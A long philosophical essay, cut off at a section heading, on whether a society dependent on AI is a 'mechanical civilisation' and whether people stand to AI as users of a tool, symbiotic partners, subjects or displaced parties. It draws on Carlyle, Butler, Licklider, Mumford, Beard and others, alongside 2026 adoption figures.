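# Whether a civilisation that depends on AI is a mechanical civilisation, and whether its people live with AI in symbiosis or subjugation

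## The two questions and the terms they need

A mechanical civilisation is, in the loosest sense, one that takes its character from its machines. Thomas Carlyle called his own age mechanical in 1829, with looms and steam engines in mind. Samuel Butler wondered in 1863 whether people were becoming the servants of their machines. Both ideas are current again because of artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work, such as writing, planning and judging, that people once needed other people to do.

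Carlyle's thought answers a question of classification, about what kind of civilisation this is, while Butler's belongs to a question of relationship, about how people and machines stand to each other. Most views on the relationship fit one of four descriptions. The first is that AI is a tool, where people supply the aims and the judgement and the machine extends what they can do. The second is symbiosis, a close and lasting association between two unlike parties. The third is subjugation, a lasting arrangement that dominates people or makes them serve ends that are not theirs. Finally, some foresee displacement, the process by which a civilisation stops needing people and people stop influencing what it does.

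An answer about classification does not settle the relationship. Suppose two cities buy the same AI system and give it the same work: it schedules hospital operations, sets the bus timetable and decides who gets public housing. In one city an elected council writes the system's priorities, hears appeals against its decisions and could change supplier next year. In the other nobody can see the priorities or contest a decision, and the officials who used to do the work have retired. Count the machines, or the share of decisions that pass through them, and the two cities are equally mechanical. Their residents nevertheless stand in very different relations to the system. It works the other way round as well. A farming village with a single machine in it, which decides whose field gets water, is hardly a mechanical civilisation, but its farmers may well be subject to that machine or to whoever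 owns it. (The separation is less clean if "mechanical" describes people's habits of mind and not their equipment, which is one of the word's several senses.)

### Use, reliance, dependence and exit cost

Arguments about AI often confuse use, reliance and dependence. A person uses a technology when they employ it, however rarely, and relies on it when they plan on it working. The exit cost of a technology is what a person or society would lose by ceasing to use it, taking into account any skills and institutions that have lapsed in the meantime. They depend on the technology when its exit cost is large, whether or not they chose to rely on it.

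Gene Walinski, aged 70, works in the electrical department of a Home Depot in Florida. About once an hour, according to The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*, he consults an AI assistant on his phone to answer customers' questions about goods he does not know well, and he thinks his job "would suffer" if he couldn't. He uses the assistant and, by his own account, relies on it, but it is doubtful that he depends on it, because without it he would ask a colleague or leave more questions unanswered. If the shop stopped training its staff because the assistant could answer questions about the stock, and the colleague who understood wiring retired, the assistant would be harder to give up even though Walinski used it no more often than before, and customers who had never used a chatbot might depend on one too.

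We cannot tell from dependence alone which of the four descriptions is right. Many diabetics depend on insulin without being ruled by it, but a company with a monopoly on insulin could use their dependence to control them.

Most of the available figures measure use of AI, which was very widespread by late 2026. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and OpenAI had begun offering its $20-a-month subscribers agents that run all the time and act without a prompt. Microsoft found that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, with 28.8% in the global North and 16.2% in the South, as Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reported. Survey estimates of daily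 or near-daily use in the US differ. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily in February and 51% did not use them at all, whereas Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* put the share using AI at least six days a week at 8% in March and 19% in August. Among US workers, 52% used AI in their jobs in the second quarter and 47% said their organisation had adopted it, according to Gallup polling reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Some governments plan to go much further. The United Arab Emirates aims to deliver half of its federal services with AI agents within two years, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). However, Microsoft found that fewer than 10% of the workplace interactions it analysed automated a task completely,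 according to Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026), so most people at work seem to be getting help with tasks rather than handing them over. These figures count people and occasions of use, and a high count is only weak evidence of how much anyone would lose if the service stopped.

### What biologists mean by symbiosis

The German botanist Anton de Bary popularised the word "symbiosis" among scientists in 1879. He used it for organisms of different species living together, and deliberately included harmful associations. Biologists commonly divide symbiosis into three forms by how it affects each partner's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. In mutualism, both partners gain. In commensalism, one gains and the other is unaffected, as when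 small fish ride on sharks and eat their leftovers. In parasitism, one gains and the other is harmed.

Everyday speech uses "symbiosis" to mean only mutualism, and for a long time many biologists did the same. Martin and Schwab (2012), in *Symbiosis*, trace the confusion back to at least 1893, when the botanist Roscoe Pound complained that people were confusing the two words, although most plant symbioses involved no mutualism. In 1937 a committee of American parasitologists left the question largely unsettled, advising writers to define the term whenever they used it. The broad sense has since recovered, and all ten of the general biology textbooks that Martin and Schwab cite adopt it, explicitly or implicitly.

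The relation between two organisms can also shift from one category to another as the partners develop or their surroundings change, which is why *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes* treats the three forms as parts of a continuum. Even at a single moment, one partner can both harm and help the other. Bosch and colleagues point out that the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* raises its host's risk of ulcers and of one kind of stomach cancer while lowering the risk of childhood asthma and some cancers of the oesophagus. AI may likewise be a mutualist in some respects and a parasite in others.

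Dependence is a separate matter. Biologists call an association obligate if at least one partner cannot survive without the other, and facultative if both can. A tapeworm depends wholly on its host, but the host would be better off without it.

Symbiosis and subjugation can therefore overlap. As biologists use the word, symbiosis includes associations in which one party lives at the other's expense. Even if the word is restricted to mutualism, mutual gain is compatible with control. Many writers who restrict it this way give the example of leaf-cutting ants, which tend gardens of fungus. Martin and Schwab report that W. B. McDougall objected in 1918 that this relationship was essentially no different from a man's with his vegetable garden. Gardening has benefited cabbages, if benefit is measured by their number, but the gardener controls how they live. So showing that people and AI both gain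 would still leave open whether people live under domination, meaning subject to a power that can interfere with them at will and unchecked, even if it never does.

The biological terms are also hard to apply to AI. People who ask whether AI is good for them are not usually asking how many descendants they will have, and it is not obvious what would count as fitness for software. Anyone who calls AI a parasite therefore has to say who or what benefits. It might be the program, but it might just as well be the company that sells it, in which case the complaint is about a relationship between people.

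### Licklider's four arrangements

The American psychologist Licklider (1960) made the biological term "symbiosis" standard in computing with *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He began with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig, so the insect cannot eat without the tree, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. Licklider took his definition of symbiosis from a Webster's dictionary and put the word "cooperative" in front of it, so he plainly meant obligate mutualism. He was proposing something he did not think existed yet, and he distinguished it from three other ways of combining people and machines.

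Licklider took the name of the oldest, "mechanically extended man", from a 1954 paper by J. D. North. In this arrangement the human operator supplied "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion", and the machinery merely extended the arm and, later, the eye. Licklider denied that this was symbiosis, because there was only one kind of organism and everything else was there to help it. It matches what later writers mean by tool use.

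Automation had meanwhile produced something close to the reverse. In some large computer-centred control systems, Licklider wrote, the people who remained were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the engineers had found infeasible to automate. He suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines", and said they had started out to be fully automatic and fallen short. This is the closest the paper comes to describing subjugation, but the match is rough. An operator who fills the gaps in a machine's abilities helps it work, but he may still be free to go home after his shift and look for another job. Licklider also granted that every man-made system is meant to help somebody, if only people outside it. An operator who serves ends that are not his own may therefore be serving a general or an employer through the machine.

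Symbiosis was to be different from both. Licklider based his case for it partly on a small study of himself in 1957, in which he recorded what he did in the hours he regarded as work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, he spent several hours calculating to put the data into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. Worse, he found that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable. He admitted that one man observing himself is thin evidence, but the study explains the division of labour he had in mind. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the graphs. People would frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the rare situations that no program covered.

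In the fourth arrangement, machines do the thinking alone. Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then believed only it could do, and he said that symbiosis was probably not the ultimate pattern for complex technological systems. He said this partly to avoid arguing with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, to whom he was content to concede "dominance in the distant future". This arrangement again corresponds only loosely to displacement, because Licklider was writing about who thinks best, and displacement also concerns who has influence. For example, the owner of a firm may employ people much cleverer than herself and still decide what the firm does.

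It matters a great deal who sets the goals in the symbiotic arrangement. In the paper's opening summary, Licklider says without qualification that men will set them. In the body, he says people will supply both the goals and the motivation, "at least in the early years". He does not say who will set the goals afterwards, or what would bring the early years to an end. He expects the machine to do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as it profitably can, but gives it a "clearly secondary status" in those areas.

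That conflicts with how some later writers describe him. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) calls Licklider's vision a "co-equal" partnership and traces to it the idea that AI should be a teammate, in contrast to a rival tradition in which AI should be a tool. This is partly right, since Licklider did want to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague whose competence supplements one's own. But the computer would be a junior colleague, because it would never set the goals and the human would always evaluate its work. If the test is who supplies the aims, Licklider's symbiosis belongs with tool use. The difference is that the user of a tool arrives with the problem already formulated, whereas Licklider wanted the computer to help formulate it, by exposing flaws in the reasoning and turning up possibilities the user had not foreseen. The fig tree and the wasp are no guide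 here, since neither sets goals for the other.

A study group working on the Air Force's future research estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop man-computer symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, and whether the period of symbiosis is now ending is disputed. He was more definite about the order, expecting partnership first and the dominance of machines later. A person could therefore consistently accept both symbiosis and displacement as descriptions of different periods.

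## What makes a civilisation mechanical, and whether AI does

Joschka Fischer, a former German foreign minister, wrote in Project Syndicate's *Is AI a Master or Slave?* (2023) that humanity's development "from a human civilization into a machine one" might end in the removal of people altogether. On his account, people would disappear only after the machine civilisation had arrived, if at all, so the term cannot just mean a civilisation without people. Writers have called a civilisation mechanical because it rests on machinery, because its people think mechanically, because it uses people as parts of a machine, because machines run it, or because it contains only machines. A society can fit one of these descriptions without fitting another, and AI is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

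### Resting on machinery

The American historian Charles Beard gives the plainest account in *Whither Mankind* (1928). He set aside tribal and nomadic societies and divided the rest into three types: agricultural, urban but without machines, and "mechanical and scientific". He classified societies by how people got their living, so he dismissed contrasts between East and West or between medieval and modern. The castles at Osaka and Warwick differed in line and colour, he wrote, but both were stone buildings with the same purpose. He also thought a Buddhist monk would feel at home with a Catholic monk from Ravenna, and that neither would enjoy the company of a Methodist parson in Zenith, the novelist Sinclair Lewis's fictional American business city.

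In Beard's account, a mechanical civilisation has power-driven machinery that exceeds the physical limits of the people directing it, scientific research that keeps the machinery developing, and mass production for mass markets. It also changes constantly, as when electricity began to displace steam almost as soon as steam was established. Beard distinguished this type of civilisation from capitalism because he expected ordinary people's desire for goods and comforts to outlast any particular way of organising production.

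By this standard an AI-dependent society must be mechanical, since AI runs on chips and power stations. But it would be mechanical without AI too. Beard thought the United States already qualified in 1928, and if every AI system stopped tomorrow, Americans would still depend on power-driven machinery. AI may be new in that it goes beyond some of people's mental limits, while Beard wrote of machines that go beyond their physical ones. He also assumed that people would direct the machines, and we cannot tell from the equipment whether they still do.

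The American critic Lewis Mumford agreed that machinery had transformed the West, but he thought historians who began the story with James Watt's steam engine started about seven centuries too late. In *Technics and Civilization*, Mumford (1934) described "our mechanical civilization" as a convergence of habits, ideas and ways of living with technical instruments, and argued that people had become mechanical before they perfected complicated machines. He considered the clock the most important machine. Monks lived by a strict rule and needed to know when to ring their bells. Towns adopted the habit of regular hours, and by about 1345 people commonly divided the hour into sixty minutes. Eventually they ate by the clock rather than when they were hungry.

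Some of Mumford's account is conjecture. He tells the story of a tenth-century monk who invented the mechanical clock, admits that historians have discredited it, and still calls it accurate in its implications, which is a weak argument. Beard thought that a country that adopts machinery also acquires the social habits that go with it, and gave Japan as his example. Mumford disagreed, and thought the habits came first and were then expressed in machines. He also divided the history of "the machine civilization" into three overlapping phases, as extracts in P2P Foundation's *Lewis Mumford on the Evolution of Technology* show. On his view, then, a society that is already mechanical can become mechanical in a new way, and AI could be a further phase of that kind but not the first.

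### Mechanical habits of thought

A century before Mumford, Carlyle already identified a mechanical age mainly by its habits. *Signs of the Times* (1829) begins with looms and steamships but soon turns to institutions: schools that teach by a fixed system, the Bible Society with its fundraising, royal academies, and the public meeting with its committee and prospectus. Each used rules to get what people had once got through somebody's gift or conviction. Carlyle wrote that people had grown "mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand", meaning that they had lost faith in individual effort and expected happiness to follow from arranging outward things correctly. He called the study of such arrangements Mechanics and contrasted it with Dynamics, which deals with love, fear, wonder and other inward forces that he thought no calculation of profit and loss could capture.

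Carlyle wanted to keep Mechanics, but in better proportion to the inward life. He granted that machines had left people better fed, clothed and housed, and he thought that too much attention to the inward life led to superstition and fanaticism. Much of his evidence is historical, and he selects it to fit his argument. He says that science began in the obscure private rooms of men like Kepler and Newton and owed little to institutions, but Kepler was mathematician to an emperor and Newton held a chair at Cambridge. Spain is a better example. Carlyle thought the Spaniards of the sixteenth century were the noblest nation in Europe and those of 1829 the lowest, although they had the same government at both dates. If he is right, institutions alone cannot explain the change, though his ranking of nations by nobility is hard to check.

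The American lawyer Timothy Walker published a reply in 1831, and Cardoso (2008) quotes its central argument in *Perfect Slaves*. Walker argued that people must meet their bodily wants before they do anything else, and that the more of this work they can make inert matter do, the more time they have for their minds. If nobody had to labour for food and shelter, he wrote, nothing would prevent all mankind from becoming "philosophers, poets, and votaries of art". He regarded the workers whom machinery put out of work as a temporary inconvenience. Cardoso imagines a cynical reader asking why those workers had not taken up poetry, and thinks Walker failed to see what was happening in the factories.

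Walker gives a good reason to think that machinery need not make people mechanical, and Carlyle could have accepted it. They disagree about what people do with the time that machines save them. Carlyle would expect them to organise their leisure much as they had organised their work, and Walker would expect them to read Plato. Neither offers much evidence. Walker also had in mind that machines would do the drudgery and people would keep the thinking, but AI systems can now write essays and verse too. People with free time can still write poems, just as they still run races despite having cars. But they would lose the need to think, which has made many people use their minds who would not have chosen to.

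An AI-dependent society would be mechanical in Carlyle's sense only if its people treated most of life as a matter of finding the right procedure. Suppose two people use a chatbot every day. One asks it for the most effective way to console a bereaved friend and sends the friend the result. The other has it fill in her tax return and spends the afternoon with a bereaved friend of her own. Only the first treats consolation as a procedure, but a survey of how often people use AI would not distinguish between them.

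It is therefore hard to say whether today's societies are mechanical, and harder to say that AI is the reason. Carlyle thought Britain was mechanical in 1829, and the German industrialist Walther Rathenau thought much the same of his own time in 1912. Staley reports in *The Interwar Period as a Machine Age* that Rathenau listed the forms "mechanisation" took for the economist, the geographer, the politician and several others, and found in all of them a spirit of "standardised thinking devoid of surprise and humour". If the observers who have said this for nearly two centuries are right, societies became mechanical long before AI, which could at most have made them more so.

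### People as the parts of a machine

By the 1960s Mumford had come to believe that the first great machines were made of people. His *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) describes the "complex human machines" of early kingdoms, whose "specialized, standardized, replaceable, interdependent parts" were labourers, soldiers and officials. He wrote that these machines could exert thousands of horsepower centuries before anyone harnessed a horse. He later called such an organisation a "megamachine". Loeb's *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* explains that Mumford dated its beginnings to the fourth millennium BC, when kings first gained the power to assemble people on such a scale, and counted the pyramids among its products. Each person had an assigned place in an undertaking that served the king's purpose.

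Mumford's cases go beyond the division of labour because the labourers are interchangeable, nobody consults them about what the work is for, and physical coercion backs the system. A string quartet also has specialised and interdependent parts, but its members would notice if somebody replaced the cellist, and the cellist has a say in what they play. Mumford did not think that large numbers of machines must lead to the kind of system he described. Loeb reports that Mumford contrasted "authoritarian" systems with "democratic" ones, meaning small-scale technologies that need people's active engagement and leave them their autonomy.

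An AI-dependent society would be a megamachine if most of its people did interchangeable work, under a system's instructions, for ends they had no part in choosing. A courier comes close if an app sets her next stop, her route and the minutes allowed, and the company can give her round to someone else tomorrow, although she can resign, which a pyramid labourer could not. The Florida shop worker who asks an AI assistant about electrical goods is far from this, since he decides when to ask and what to do with the answer. Both kinds of work exist today, but surveys of AI use are a poor guide to how common each is, because they mostly measure whether people use AI, not whether software directs their work.

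The more work AI does by itself, the fewer human parts the megamachine needs. Mumford anticipated this in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), where, as Loeb explains, the modern megamachine steadily replaces its people with actual cogs and computers. A society could therefore stop being a megamachine of the ancient kind by automating, but its people might be no freer. If such a society is still mechanical, that is because machines run it.

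### Machines that decide, and machines alone

Mumford put what he called "the Central Computer" at the head of the new megamachine, where it had taken over the divine king's role as ultimate decision-maker. But in a letter that Loeb quotes, he feared that people's whole lives would be in the hands of "those who control the system", which sounds like rule by people who use a computer. The difference matters in practice. Removing a ruling group may be enough if it is giving its own orders through a machine, but if the machine is making the decisions, new officials would have as little to decide as the old ones.

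Any definition of a machine-run society also has to say which decisions count. A city's traffic lights make far more decisions than its council, but nobody thinks they govern the city. It seems better to count only important decisions, such as those about laws, budgets, war and who receives what, and to ask whether a person could in practice have decided them differently. A society would then be machine-run if AI systems made most of these decisions and no human body ordinarily reviewed the results. This definition fits Mumford's condition for using computers safely, which, according to Loeb, was that the people using them should scrutinise the programming and reserve the right of final decision.

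No country meets this test in late 2026. People still pass the budgets and command the armies. The United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents in its federal services would hand over many administrative decisions, but delivering a service is different from deciding which services to provide. At work, Microsoft's figures suggest that most users still take some part in producing the result. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can keep their offices while losing their influence, and an official who signs whatever the system recommends would still count as taking part.

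The most literal kind of mechanical civilisation has no people at all. The idea appears in writing on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, as a guess about what astronomers might find. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, argued in 2003 that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is no longer biological. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so any civilisation we detect is likely to be much older than ours. Dick also held that cultures improve their own intelligence whenever they can. A civilisation that has had millions of years to do so has probably switched to artificial minds, and its biological period would have been so short that we would be unlikely to observe it. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has detected an extraterrestrial civilisation of either kind, and our own is still biological.

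To qualify on this reading, the machines would have to keep themselves going, which means mining the metals, making the parts and generating the power. Today's AI systems cannot do that without people. A society that depends on AI also cannot be mechanical in this sense, because it must still include people who depend on AI. Fischer fears that an AI-dependent society will turn into a mechanical one. That claim needs a separate argument, and history so far gives it little support, since the human population has grown enormously as dependence on machinery has increased.

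### From dependence to a kind of civilisation

Samuel Butler noticed that increase and drew a gloomy conclusion from it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The chapters called *The Machines* present a treatise by a writer in an imaginary country who wants his fellow citizens to destroy their machinery. The writer argues that the population has grown because of steam, so suddenly taking steam away would not return people to their former state. It would be as though the population had doubled with no extra food. He concludes that such machines are almost as necessary to our civilisation as air is to our bodies. Giving up steam would have done enormous harm. Does it follow that Victorian Britain was a steam civilisation?

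Depending on AI is too weak a reason to call ours an AI civilisation, though people often treat our present or future dependence as sufficient without defending the inference. A modern state could not keep its laws, debts or medical records without writing, but "literate civilisation" describes ancient Athens, Ming China and present-day Denmark equally well, so we learn very little from the label about how any of them worked. The people of Chicago depend on farms as completely as medieval peasants did, since both would starve without them. Yet Beard put peasants in an agricultural civilisation and industrial America in a mechanical one, and Americans' need for farms doesn't make his classification wrong. If dependence were enough, the United States would be an agricultural, literate, electrical and antibiotic civilisation all at once, and the labels would be true but useless.

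The historian Karl Wittfogel, in *Oriental Despotism* (1957), called ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia and imperial China "hydraulic" societies because large-scale irrigation shaped how they were governed, as well as watering their crops. Large canals and flood banks need many workers at once, so somebody has to conscript them, feed them and tell them where to dig. That requires records, a calendar and officials. Such an administration can also collect taxes and raise armies, and Wittfogel thought that no landowner or church in these societies was strong enough to resist it. He did not call a society hydraulic if its farmers relied on small local works, as in Japan, even though their rice needed just as much water.

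Other scholars have disputed much of this. The archaeologist Robert Adams argued that in Mesopotamia cities and rulers came before the largest canals, whereas Wittfogel's account needs the canals to come first. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing found that farmers in Bali had long coordinated their irrigation through a network of water temples, with little direction from any king. Mumford was more cautious than Wittfogel, naming irrigation as only one of the inventions that early authoritarian systems drew on, along with writing, mathematics and astronomy. This evidence weakens Wittfogel's history but supports his distinction, since the Balinese depended on irrigation without coming under a despot. We have to find out in each case how a technology has shaped a society's institutions, because we can't infer it from how much people depend on the technology.

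So we need at least two conditions besides dependence. First, the technology must have shaped the society's main institutions, so that they would be recognisably different if people had met the same needs in some other way. Second, it must set the society apart from the societies we compare it with. Food fails the second condition because every society arranges itself around food. The clock fits both conditions well. It meets no bodily need, but if Mumford is right, it reorganised work, sleep and meals. Antibiotics fit the first condition badly because parliaments and markets would look much the same without them, although many people would die. Butler's writer also seems to have seen the need for a similar condition. After describing how much people depend on machines, he adds that machines "act upon man and make him man", as much as man makes them.

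AI does not yet do well by this standard. Courts, wages, the school year and the working week are all older than AI, and most organisations have so far fitted it into existing jobs. But if firms stopped taking on junior lawyers because AI could do their work, and the profession had to find another way to train senior ones, AI would have reshaped an institution, and the new arrangement might be hard to undo. Enough changes like that would justify talk of an AI civilisation, but for now it is safer to describe ours as a mechanical civilisation of Beard's kind that has recently acquired AI.

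With these additions, a country that depends less on AI can also count as more mechanical. A country that rebuilt its courts around an AI system it could give up next year with little difficulty would better fit the description than one that had come to need AI for its water supply but had changed nothing else.

### Whether AI is mechanical

So far, AI has been assumed to be machinery. Whether that is right depends on what "mechanical" is contrasted with, and people have drawn different contrasts.

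The British mathematician Alan Turing gave "mechanical" an exact meaning in 1936. He started with a person calculating by rule with pencil and paper, and broke the work into steps too small to need any insight. His abstract machine has a finite number of possible states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At each step it reads one square. The symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. A procedure is mechanical if a finite table of such rules can carry it out. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of any other if its tape contains the other machine's table.

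Every computer program, including a chatbot, is mechanical in this sense. A chatbot turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many billions of times, and picks the next word, or piece of a word, according to the resulting probabilities. A clerk with enough paper and a list of random digits could do the same by hand, though the first word would take more than a lifetime. Training is mechanical too, since a program adjusts the chatbot's internal numbers by a fixed rule to reduce errors. But this sense is too broad to distinguish a chatbot from a payroll program. It also doesn't imply that the results are dull or easy to predict, and Turing said that machines often took him by surprise.

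People who complain of a mechanical civilisation are usually contrasting machines with living things. The German writer Oswald Spengler built *The Decline of the West* (1918) on that contrast. As Staley describes it, Spengler separated an "organic" way of experiencing the world, through forms, symbols and unrepeatable events, from a "mechanistic" one, through laws, formulas and systems. In a summary by Mumford that Loeb quotes, every culture passes from the living to the mechanical as it passes from spring to winter. On this view, a mechanical civilisation is an old one near the end of its life. Beard suspected that the theory merely expressed a Prussian landowner's grudge against the bankers and manufacturers of the cities, and he complained that Spengler never explained why the changes he listed amounted to a decline. The remark about motives proves nothing, but the complaint is fair. Spengler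 gives no clear way to tell whether a society that depends on AI is growing or declining.

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had earlier used the same two words the other way round. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he called the bond between people who are alike, with the same work and beliefs, "mechanical solidarity", as in a small traditional village. He called the bond between people who differ and need one another, as the organs of a body do, "organic solidarity", and he saw it in the industrial city, which Spengler thought mechanical.

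In Durkheim's usage, people's dependence on each other counts against calling their society mechanical. AI might increase or reduce that dependence. If it allows people to specialise further, they will need one another more. But if they all take their legal, medical and moral advice from the same few systems, they may need one another less and come to think more alike, which Durkheim would have had to call a move back towards the mechanical.

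Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, thinks the contrast between mechanism and organism is out of date. In *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) he traces it back to Kant, who compared a watch with a tree. One part of a watch moves another but does not produce or repair it, whereas the leaves of a tree feed the trunk that bears them. Critics of the early factories could reasonably class their machines with the watch, because cause and effect ran in one direction, from the boiler to the loom. Hui argues that cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control by feedback, changed this. It led to machines that compare their results with a goal and correct what they do next, so that they can make use of accidents. Learning programs go further and alter the settings that govern their own responses. Hui does not conclude that such machines are alive, but he thinks that anyone who attacks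 them as rigid and lifeless is criticising the wrong kind of machine, and may overlook the dangers of systems that adapt.

This seems right about the machines, though the change is older than the word "cybernetics". In *Statues of Daedalus*, the American writer Michael Harrington (1965) defined automation as machines that feed back information and adjust themselves. In *The Machines*, from 1872, Butler's writer had already pointed to the governor by which a steam engine regulates its own power, and asked the reader to imagine a hundred thousand years of such improvements. If feedback takes a machine out of the class of watches, some steam engines in Victorian Britain were already outside it. AI systems differ from these engines in how much they can change in response to what happens.

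Turing and Hui can both be right. Each step of a learning program follows a rule, yet the whole program can correct itself, just as a tree can even though each chemical reaction in it presumably follows a law. AI is therefore mechanical in the sense of "working by rule" but not in the sense of "fixed in its responses". This distinction makes no difference to most senses of "mechanical civilisation". Beard's classification requires only machinery, which a data centre is in either case, and Carlyle was describing people. The distinction does matter for a society run by machines. Someone may dread such a society because they expect it to make no allowance for their circumstances, but an adaptive system could take everyone's circumstances into account. That might make it kinder than a human bureaucracy but also harder to resist, since it could adjust to each person's resistance as well.

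The writer in *The Machines* disputes the contrast by arguing that people are as regular as engines. He says a man's action at any moment depends only on his constitution and the forces acting on him, so he behaves "as certainly and regularly as though he were a machine". We don't see this regularity because we never know all the forces. Friends object that a flame put to dry shavings always sets them alight, while a frightened coward does not always run. He answers that no two cowards are exactly alike. If two were, and they met exactly the same terror, few people would expect one to run and the other to stay.

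The writer then considers the objection that an engine with its steam up cannot help going, whereas its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. He replies that the driver chooses to stop only at points other people have fixed, or when there is something on the line. The driver obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, and he will stop driving if they withhold them, as the engine will stop if it runs short of fuel. The writer concludes that the difference between a man's life and a machine's is "one rather of degree than of kind", though he allows that some differences in kind remain. For example, people cope better with emergencies, but he adds that machines are still in their infancy.

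The argument is meant to raise the status of machines by showing that an engine's regularity does not prove it lifeless. It could also make the word "mechanical" useless. If the word means "predictable by someone who knew everything", and if the writer is right, then every village and monastery was mechanical, and so is a falling leaf. Carlyle would have had nothing to contrast his own age with. Pannese, in *The Non-Orientability of the Mechanical in Thomas Carlyle's Early Essays*, observes that the distinction between human and machine was getting harder to maintain in the nineteenth century, while Carlyle's criticism relied on free will as the mark of the inward life. Carlyle knew of this danger and mocked it, quoting with relish the supposed discovery that the brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile.

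He could have given a better answer, because most senses of "mechanical" don't depend on free will. Even if everything people do has a cause, some societies live by power-driven machinery and others by oxen, and only some people work as replaceable parts. Carlyle's contrast also partly holds. A man who keeps a promise out of love and a man who keeps it after working out the profit act from different causes, and a society full of people like the first would differ from one full of people like the second.

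Hunger may well explain why the engine driver turns up for work, but he can also wonder what the railway is for, or join a strike. These acts may also have causes, but the causes work through his own view of his situation. In *The Machines*, the writer comes close to granting this when he admits that the man is conscious of his wants and the engine does not seem to be, but he dismisses the difference as temporary. He was wrong about steam engines, but people still disagree about whether any AI system has a view of its own situation in the sense that the driver does.

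## The case that AI is a tool or an extension of people

If machines have no view of their own situation, it is natural to think of them as tools, or even as parts of the people who use them. Samuel Butler argued for this in "Lucubratio Ebria", an essay published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1865. Two years earlier, he had written a letter predicting that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. His *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints both. In the essay, Butler now thought it a mistake to regard machines as creatures in their own right and to expect them to triumph over mankind, and he attributed this mistake to "a previous correspondent of this paper" without saying that he was that correspondent.

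Butler's new view was that machines are limbs. Other animals get their limbs through natural selection, but people can deliberately add limbs outside their bodies. He thought this began when some ape picked up a stick. In his account, carrying sticks for millions of years enabled the species to walk upright, and it also used them to hit others and lever things up. The mind grew as well, because the hand gave it more things to examine. By the nineteenth century an Englishman's limbs included his umbrella, his watch and the pocket-book where he kept his memory. This history is doubtful, since fossils suggest that our ancestors walked upright long before the oldest known stone tools, though sticks would have left no trace. But Butler's claim that machines are limbs doesn't depend on how people came to have them.

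If Butler is right that machines are limbs, we have little reason to fear that they will enslave us, because limbs have no purposes that could conflict with ours. Two of his examples count against this. His best-developed specimen of humanity has "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman". The coachman has purposes of his own, so a limb in Butler's sense can apparently want what its owner doesn't. Butler also describes a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once, but the passengers have only paid a fare, and the train goes where the company has laid its track. People who subscribe to an AI service are in much the same position. Butler did notice that limbs cost money, and he concluded, half joking, that rich and poor were different species and that the Rothschilds were the most astonishing organisms the world had seen.

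In *Erewhon*, Butler gave the two views to rival writers. The one who defends machinery in *The Machines* repeats much of the essay and adds a description of a man digging. In his account, the spade's handle is like the knob at the end of the man's arm bone, the shaft is an extra bone, and the iron plate is a new kind of hand. His only serious fear is that machines will protect weak people from competition until the human body degenerates, leaving "nothing but soul and mechanism". It is hard to see why this should worry him, because if a spade is as much a part of the man as his forearm, it should not matter much which of them does the work. He loses the debate, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years.

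### Extending the intellect

Most of Butler's limbs add strength or speed. A century later, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, by the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1963), set out how machines might extend thinking. Engelbart defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, to understand it well enough for their own needs, and to solve it. He listed four means of doing this: artefacts, language, methods, and training in the use of the other three. He wanted to improve the whole system, a trained person together with their artefacts, language and methods. A better computer might therefore not augment people who haven't learned to use it, just as a car doesn't help someone get through traffic if they have never learned to drive.

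Engelbart thought that people learn and act only in small steps, and that augmentation works by dividing large problems into steps small enough for them. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning, composing and dictating, each of which involves smaller processes, and the memo may itself be a small part of organising a committee. Artefacts carry out some of these processes without human intervention, and Engelbart included those in the person's own repertoire, alongside what the person does unaided. On his account, automating a step does not end tool use, because a person still arranges that step along with many others.

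The idea that AI extends people fits less well when the machine takes most of the steps. A lawyer who asks an AI system to find the weak point in a contract, and then sees for herself why it is weak, has gained understanding, as Engelbart wanted. If she forwards the system's new draft to her client unread, she has solved the problem but understands it no better than before. Engelbart would probably have counted that as augmentation too, since his list of gains includes solving problems that the person could not solve before. But the system then extends the lawyer in the way that staff extend their employer.

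### Otto's notebook

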